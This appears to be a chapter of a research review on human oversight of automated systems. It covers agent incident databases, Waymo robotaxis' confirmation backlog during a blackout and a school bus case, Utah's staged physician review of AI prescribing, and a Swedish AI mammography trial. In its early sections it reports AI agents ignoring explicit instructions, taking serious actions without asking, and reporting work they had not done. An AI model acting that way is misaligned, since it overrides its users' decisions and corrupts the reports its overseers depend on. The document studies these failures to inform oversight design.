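The 22% does not measure the share of agents' errors that people overlook, because the database could include these 152 incidents only after somebody noticed them. The collection also goes back to 2016 and defines agents broadly enough to include chatbots and voice assistants. In 453 of the incidents, a person was involved in each contribution the system made, and an agent took the lead in only the other 242.

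The PocketOS accident is one of 60 in which people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it. Agents that took the lead were involved in 54 of them. Yue's is one of 42 in which an attempt to stop the system or hand control to a person failed, and 25 of those involved the less autonomous systems. Wang, Zhu and colleagues decline to draw conclusions from these counts because they depend on what people report, though it makes sense that faster, more independent agents leave less time to react.

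*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) examines users' complaints about AI agents. The researchers collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and used a language model to find 4,367 that described an agent handling a task in ways its user had not expected. They sorted the 6,623 separate complaints in these posts into 23 categories. Of these complaints, 13.0% were about agents ignoring an explicit instruction, 4.2% were about agents taking a serious action without asking, and 1.2% were about agents asking when they should simply have continued.

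They then surveyed 73 experienced users, who each read short scenarios for five of the categories. Users tended to rate the more severe failures as harder to notice, and the rank correlation between severity and ease of noticing was −0.61 across the 23 categories. The severe, hard-to-notice failures included acting without permission and reporting work that the agent had not done.

If those ratings are accurate, people will tend to miss the errors that matter most. But the ratings are opinions about scenarios, and nobody tested whether the participants could spot the failures. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less severe and easier to notice than people who had only imagined it. Some of the correlation could therefore arise because unfamiliar failures seem both more severe and harder to notice.

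The survey also asked what people would change in the longer term. The most common answer was to give the agent new instructions, which made up 36% of the proposed remedies. People who had lived through a failure favoured instructions and manual checks, while those who had only imagined one more often suggested restricting the agent's permissions. The first group may rely on instructions because they are quick to write, but the two deletions show that instructions don't reliably prevent actions that are hard to undo.

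### Errors that never become incidents

Incident collections cannot show what share of errors people catch, because they include few of the caught ones. Suppose reviewers at one company refuse 990 of 1,000 dangerous commands, and reviewers at another refuse 10 of 20. Each company has ten accidents, so a database of all the accidents would show the same number for both, even though the first company's catch rate is 99% and the second's is 50%. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a rare published example of a catch, in which a human reviewer refused an unsanctioned code change that an agent had proposed during a test.

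Errors that nobody notices are missing too, and news coverage favours dramatic losses over small ones. Users' memories do not make up for these omissions, since only 36 of the 73 people in the survey by Mittal and colleagues could describe a specific failure before they saw the scenarios. How often a category appeared on Reddit was also unrelated to how many participants had experienced it.

According to Wang, Zhu and colleagues, neither database records how much autonomy the agent had, how many actions it took between the last human input and the harm, whether a checkpoint existed, or whether anyone could undo the result. Researchers would need those details to compare agents that stopped often with agents that stopped rarely, even among the failures that became public.

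## Robotaxis waiting for human confirmation in a power cut

The agents in both of those accidents carried on when they should have waited for a person. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis had the opposite problem during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. They stopped to request confirmation from people, and sent so many requests at once that some taxis stood in the road waiting for a reply.

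### How a car asks for advice

Waymo runs taxis without human drivers, and software in the car does all the steering, braking and accelerating. In an unclear situation, the car can send a question to a remote worker. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares this to phoning a friend. The worker answers the question or suggests a path, and the software decides whether to use the advice. In an early 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it.

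In remote driving, by contrast, a person elsewhere controls the car's movements over a network, and even a short delay can be dangerous. Waymo says it has never used remote driving. It has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 it had used the tool only in training. Tesla's remote staff can drive its cars at up to 10 mph, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

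A Waymo car has full autonomy until it sends a question to a worker. If it then waits for the answer, it has a human in the loop for that one decision, but Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before a worker replies. The workers do not watch journeys, so they are not humans on the loop.

### The evening of the blackout

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, though, a car also sent a worker a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited at the junction for the reply.

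Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, a state regulator, that its cars had no notable trouble with dark traffic signals for the first few hours. At about 3 pm, it began returning some cars to the depot because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level and replies slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and stepped up its efforts to park its cars or return them to the depot.

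Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Some stops had other causes, such as congestion, so the total doesn't show how many cars were waiting for confirmation.

The city's account comes from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also gives the views of the fire, police and emergency management departments. Waymo's side of the table below includes a statement to the regulator, reported in Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

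| | Waymo's account | The city's account |
|---|---|---|
| Before 5 pm | No notable trouble at dark signals | A Waymo car was in the way of firefighters at the substation at about 2:20 pm |
| After 5:55 pm | Cars parked or returned to depots | Reports of problems peaked between 6 and 8 pm |
| Obstructed emergency services | A "small number of instances" | Three fire department incidents, including an ambulance delayed by 40 minutes |
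| First responders moving cars | Two known instances | At least four incidents |

The city sent the ambulance at 5:14 pm, and a stationary Waymo car blocked its way. Staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 pm and again at 5:55 pm to ask when help would arrive. Meanwhile, another car was blocking a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and a dispatcher who had called about it was on hold. Dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline that day. One lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. Waymo cars also blocked public transport vehicles in seven reported incidents and delayed one of them by 41 minutes.

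The city admits that its records are incomplete and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut. It doesn't say why each car had stopped. The car at the substation was in the way more than two hours before the surge in requests, so slow confirmations probably don't explain that incident. They are a more plausible cause of the ambulance's delay, but neither account shows that they caused it.

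### How a backlog grows

Replies can slow down suddenly when requests arrive faster than remote workers can answer them. Suppose, using invented figures, that a team can answer 60 requests a minute. At 50 requests a minute, the team keeps up. At 100, the backlog grows by 40 every minute. After ten minutes, 400 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait nearly seven minutes. If requests then fall back to 50 a minute, the backlog shrinks by only 10 a minute and takes another 40 minutes to clear.

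The delay can therefore last much longer than the surge that caused it. This may be one reason the city's reports peaked after Waymo suspended its service, although stranded cars also take time to collect.

A real backlog would behave differently in some ways. A waiting car may send no further questions, and a car that resolves its question without help leaves the queue. But stopped cars can block one another. Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, points out that workers may have to free particular cars before others can move. If they answer requests in order of arrival, they may spend time on a car that is stuck behind another. Smith speculates that poor systems for ranking and assigning requests could compound delays beyond what a shortage of workers would cause.

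Under normal conditions, a small team can serve a large fleet because the cars' problems are mostly unrelated. If 50 unrelated requests arrive in an average minute, the number typically varies by about √50, or seven, in either direction, and a minute with 100 requests would almost never occur. A power cut removes this protection because it gives many cars the same problem at once, so a problem that is rare for any one car can affect a whole fleet in the same hour.

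Requests for confirmation can also come when people are busiest. On the day of the blackout, San Francisco's 911 operators received about 40% more calls than average and the fire department 58% more, and emergency staff also had to deal with stranded cars. Waymo later acknowledged that the surge in requests had also delayed its answers on the hotline. When one user checks one agent, the check mainly takes that user's time, but here each car's question also delayed the other cars in the queue and could hold up the traffic behind it.

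Stopping is cautious for a single car, but many cars stopping in traffic can block the streets. Smith argues that a car waiting for help should keep moving safely or reach a safe place to stop. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the robotaxis' problems during the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. The two kinds of failure are hard to separate because the software determined when cars requested confirmation and where they waited, while managers determined how many people were available to answer.

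### Fewer questions after the blackout

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and was now adapting them to its larger fleet. It can now mark a region as having a power cut, so the cars have an explanation for the dark signals and send fewer confirmation requests. An automatic alert warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase.

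Waymo apologised at a city hearing in March 2026, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. The company described better training for hotline staff and a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first, but declined to say how long cars had blocked traffic or when it would have the capacity to respond faster.

The main change to the cars was therefore to make them request confirmation less often. That is sensible if workers almost always confirmed what the car was about to do, because the checks then added delay and very little safety. If workers sometimes stopped a car from entering a dangerous junction, removing checks reduces safety. Waymo has not published how often workers did this, and its total of 7,000 crossings doesn't separate those with a confirmation from those without.

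Marking a region also helps only in the kinds of emergency that Waymo has prepared for. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Koopman argues that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the government to ensure companies have backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. More staff would not help if the disaster also cut the wireless connection, a possibility Smith raises. The hotline had also failed during an earlier emergency on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without an effective response.

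### A wrong answer at a school bus

A worker who replies in time can still be wrong. At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. A Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for the bus, as state law requires. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

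This preliminary record does not explain why the worker gave the wrong answer or what the worker could see, and the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. The record does show that the car had stopped as the law required and drove on after the worker gave it false information. A catch rate does not count errors like this one, where the reviewer introduces a mistake into correct work.

Waymo, like the other companies that wrote to Senator Edward J. Markey, says its cars can reject bad advice. Markey's office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. The safeguard probably works better when the car has its own evidence against the advice, such as a cyclist detected on a suggested path. When a car sends a query about whether a bus has active signals, it may be doing so because its own evidence is unclear, and it would then have little basis for rejecting the answer.

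Markey's staff also ask whether the worker had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delayed the images. About half of Waymo's remote workers are in the Philippines, but this one was in Michigan, so overseas staffing does not explain the mistake. Waymo's median one-way delay for its US centres is about 150 milliseconds. That seems too short to matter with a stationary bus, though the NTSB has not reported the delay in this case. Waymo says it immediately withdraws a worker's certification after a mistake and requires retraining. This would not help much if an unclear picture or a badly worded question caused the mistake.

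Software, rather than remote workers, caused some of Waymo's school bus violations. In a filing with the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced earlier violations to a software release from August 2025. A car would stop or slow down for a bus, then set off again because the software wrongly classified the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Police had issued 12 citations related to this fault, and Waymo had updated all the affected cars by 17 November.

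The mistake in Austin came almost two months later. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA began examining in November 2026 whether the update had been adequate. NHTSA said most of the incidents had occurred after November 2025. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) gives counts from schools of 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, and reports that Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March. NHTSA has yet to determine the causes. The public record therefore contains one clearly documented wrong answer, but no total number of answers to compare it with.

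### Remote staffing and the safety record

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote workers were on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Each week the cars drove over four million miles and provided over 400,000 rides. There were about 43 cars per worker, and less than two minutes of staff time per ride even if the workers were never idle. Workers also check whether cars are clean and deal with collisions, so the cars must do nearly all the driving without advice.

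By the same figures, there is little spare capacity for an emergency that affects many cars at once. If all 829 cars in the blackout area had asked for help together, 70 workers would have had about 12 requests each, even with none from other cities. Waymo has not said how many workers were on duty that evening. None of the seven companies that Markey questioned would disclose how often its cars need help. Motional, a competitor, did say in its letter that help with unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. It also says paths that people have reviewed can become training data. People's answers can therefore reduce the need for later requests, as corrections do in robot training, but a falling share doesn't show how many requests remain.

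Waymo also publishes crash data, which cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Its cars had about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the 58 expected from its benchmark for human drivers. Crashes with any reported injury were 82% less frequent, at 0.67 per million miles compared with 3.77. Waymo made the comparison itself, using public crash reports and adjusting the benchmark for where its cars drive. It acknowledges that no comparison is perfect. But even if its benchmark for serious crashes were twice as high as it should be, its cars would still have had about 90% fewer.

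These figures count only crashes, so they leave out a delayed ambulance or a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone. They also come from cars that could ask for advice, and no published comparison shows how the same cars would do without it, so it is unclear how many crashes, if any, the confirmations prevented. The data do support a much narrower role for people than approving every step, since the cars made nearly all their decisions alone and still had far fewer serious crashes than the human benchmark.

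A car must also detect that it needs advice before it can ask for it. According to NHTSA, Waymo recalled cars in 2026 because they might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. Another NHTSA recall notice covers cars that might enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed. Until it could fix the software, Waymo tightened its limits on driving in bad weather and restricted the cars' use of freeways. Those limits reduce the risk even when a car doesn't detect a problem and no worker is free to answer.

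## Reducing human review in medicine by stages and by risk

Waymo reduced its cars' requests for confirmation without publishing how often a worker's answer had prevented a mistake. Regulators in Utah want evidence of that kind before they relax any checks. They let an AI system prescribe medicine with a physician approving every case at first, then reduce the review in stages if the system's record is good. A Swedish breast screening trial reduced human checks according to risk, using an AI score to decide how many radiologists looked at each scan.

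### Three stages of review in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can set aside a state rule for one company for a limited time, if the agency that regulates the profession agrees. Its first prescribing pilot was with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions but may not start a new drug or change a dose. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The AI looks up the latest prescription, asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines, and then approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician.

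The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, reduces physician review of prescription renewals in three stages. Physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals before they go to a pharmacy and the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards, then check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The first stage puts a human in the loop. From the second stage, the AI has full autonomy with later inspection, except in the cases it passes to a physician.

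Nolla Health's pilot, which began in October 2026, goes further because its AI diagnoses acne and issues new prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. But ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the second stage as covering 500 patients, with daily reviews.

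The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out a stricter scheme for pilots of this kind. At first, two independent physicians must approve each prescription. The company can apply to move to the next stage only if, over hundreds of cases, physicians have agreed with the AI at least 95% of the time and the AI has never missed a *hard stop*, a condition that requires it to block the case or hand it to a person. Weekly reviews follow, then monthly audits of at least 10% of prescriptions. A severe adverse event returns the pilot to full review.

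In an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) because physicians were still reviewing every renewal. That is a good defence of the first stage, but the board was worried about the AI authorising renewals independently, which happens only in the later stages.

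### What a clean record proves

Suppose physicians review *n* cases and find no errors. If each case has the same chance *p* of containing an error, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate compatible with it, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

| Cases reviewed | Highest error rate compatible with no errors | Chance of meeting an error that occurs once in 1,000 cases |
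|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 10% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 22% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 39% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 71% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% |

If the physicians found no errors in the 100 reviews of the acne pilot's first stage, that would rule out an AI that gets one prescription in ten wrong. It would provide almost no information about an error that occurs once in 1,000 cases, because 100 reviews would probably not include one. Even after 500 reviews, the physicians would more likely than not have seen none.

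The table assumes that physicians recognise every error in the cases they review. If they recognise only half, finding no errors in 500 cases is compatible with an error rate of 1.2%, and their chance of noticing the one-in-1,000 error falls from 39% to 22%. Physicians may also look less closely after many routine approvals, as the testers of Claude Code seemed to do.

The calculation also assumes that later cases resemble earlier ones and that the AI stays the same. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because physicians had found some of its refusals too cautious. The change may well be an improvement, but the record of a cautious version is weak evidence of how a version that approves more will perform.

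Sampling gives even less protection against rare errors. Suppose the AI issues 10,000 prescriptions, ten of them contain a serious error, and physicians later check a random 10%. On average they will see one of the ten errors, with about a 35% chance of seeing none. Sampling is better at detecting when a common error becomes more common. Any review after the prescription has gone out also depends on the mistake being reversible. A patient can stop using the wrong cream the next day, but a dangerous drug interaction may already have caused harm by then.

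### Why the list of drugs matters as much as the count

Doctronic's pilot began with 191 drugs. If the first 250 patients had each renewed one prescription, with requests spread evenly across the drugs, physicians would have seen each drug only once or twice. But common drugs probably make up most requests, so physicians may not see some of the others. An error-free record based mostly on blood pressure tablets would provide little evidence about apixaban, a blood thinner on the same list that can cause serious bleeding.

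The state has since changed the rule so that each group of medications moves to the second stage separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. It also removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a sedative that can be habit-forming, and flecainide, a heart drug that can itself cause dangerous heart rhythms. The new rule requires many more reviews, but even if reviewers found no errors in a group's 250 prescriptions, the group's true error rate could still be 1.2%.

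Limiting the drugs an AI can prescribe also limits the harm each error can do. Nolla's AI can choose only from preapproved treatments that patients apply to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not treat severe acne, anyone under 18, or anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding. Within those limits, a poor choice usually causes irritated skin or leaves the acne uncleared. A 3% error rate might be tolerable there but would be alarming for blood thinners. A narrow task also has fewer kinds of unusual case, so 100 reviews cover a larger share of them.

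These limits work only if the AI has the right information. A patient may not know she is pregnant, or may not mention it. A physician who reads the same answers would then approve the prescription too, and the case would count as agreement between the AI and the physician.

In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Mello considers most of Doctronic's drugs low risk but warns of "scope creep", in which a limited approval soon leads to much wider use. Doctronic already hopes to add injectable drugs, which it had left out for safety. Given the statistics, restarting the count for each new kind of drug would be a simple precaution.

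### What the first results measure

Doctronic's results for its first five months, published in May 2026, are based on a small sample reviewed by the company's own physicians. Fierce Healthcare reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician reviewer agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the rest, the first physician wanted more information and a second physician reviewed the request. At least one of the two found renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the AI had recommended it.

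The 97% figure is generous because a second physician reviewed only the disputed cases. That review could turn a disagreement into an agreement, but nobody rechecked the 91% to see whether the first physician had approved something unsafe. Both physicians also relied on the information the AI had gathered, so they could have missed anything it failed to ask about.

The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases. Physicians agreed with 69% of the refusals they reviewed and considered 31% too cautious. Too much caution delays patients and gives physicians more work, but it is the safer kind of error when a physician can still approve the renewal.

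Whether these figures are good enough depends on the pilot's standard. Doctronic's original agreement lists agreement with physicians as a benchmark but sets no required percentage. For Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% and 97% would both fall short of that standard. For acne, the standard is 95%, and Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with over 96% of its AI's recommendations in earlier real cases. The pilots may count disagreements differently, so these percentages can't be used to rank the systems.

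Agreement rates also give minor disagreements the same weight as dangerous mistakes. Utah addresses this partly by rating the risk of each disagreement. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no disagreement rated above "minor-to-moderate risk". Physicians were approving every request at that time, so this safety record reflects the work of both the AI and the physicians. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

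The companies also arrange much of the checking themselves. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring its own system. The state plans to have outside auditors examine the decision logs of such pilots, and has begun an independent review of Doctronic's data. Those reviews could add much more than further cases of agreement would, especially if the reviewers look for facts the AI never asked about.

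### Mammograms sorted by an AI score

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every *mammogram*, an X-ray of the breast. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*, Gommers and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could identify which mammograms needed a second reader. They randomly assigned about 106,000 women, in roughly equal numbers, to the usual double reading or to AI-supported reading.

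In the AI group, a program gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on higher-risk scans. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10, so every scan still had at least one human reader. The program analyzes images and does not act as an agent.

To find out what the readers had missed, the researchers counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. The share of cancers found at screening is then

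cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers).

| | With AI support | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI group had no more false alarms. Its rate of interval cancers was 12% lower, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the true effect could plausibly range from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore gives good evidence that AI-supported reading did not miss many more cancers, and weaker evidence that it missed fewer.

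The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% comes mainly from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, since there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have turned up at the next screening, and some might never have caused symptoms. Finding a cancer earlier can still be valuable, but the higher percentage doesn't show that each extra detection prevented a dangerous miss.

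The medical news site ecancer reported in 2026 that the trial's interim results had shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload. The rule should produce about that much: if one scan in ten gets two readers and the rest get one, 100 scans need 110 readings instead of 200, a cut of 45%.

In the AI group, radiologists had help from the scores and marks, and most scans had one reader instead of two. The results cannot separate the effects of these two changes. The AI's help may have more than made up for the loss of a second reader, or the second reader may have added little on most scans. To separate the effects, researchers would need two more groups, one in which two radiologists read every scan with the AI's help and one in which a single radiologist read most scans without it.

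Even so, this trial is much stronger evidence than Utah has so far. It had a comparison group, and interval cancers exposed some errors that every reader missed, whereas Utah's agreement rates miss any error that the AI and the physician share. The trial also shows how much data is needed to study rare errors. Fewer than two women per 1,000 had interval cancers, so even with about 106,000 women, the trial could not establish whether a 12% difference was real.

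Reducing checks by risk makes better use of people's time than reducing them equally for every case, provided the risk score is higher where errors are more likely. Utah's hard stops also sort cases by risk, using fixed rules that send complicated ones to physicians at every stage. If the AI failed to recognise a risky case in the Swedish trial and gave a cancer a low score, one radiologist still looked for it. But in the later stages of the Utah pilots, no physician sees a prescription before the AI issues it unless the AI refers the case or the patient or a pharmacist asks for a physician.
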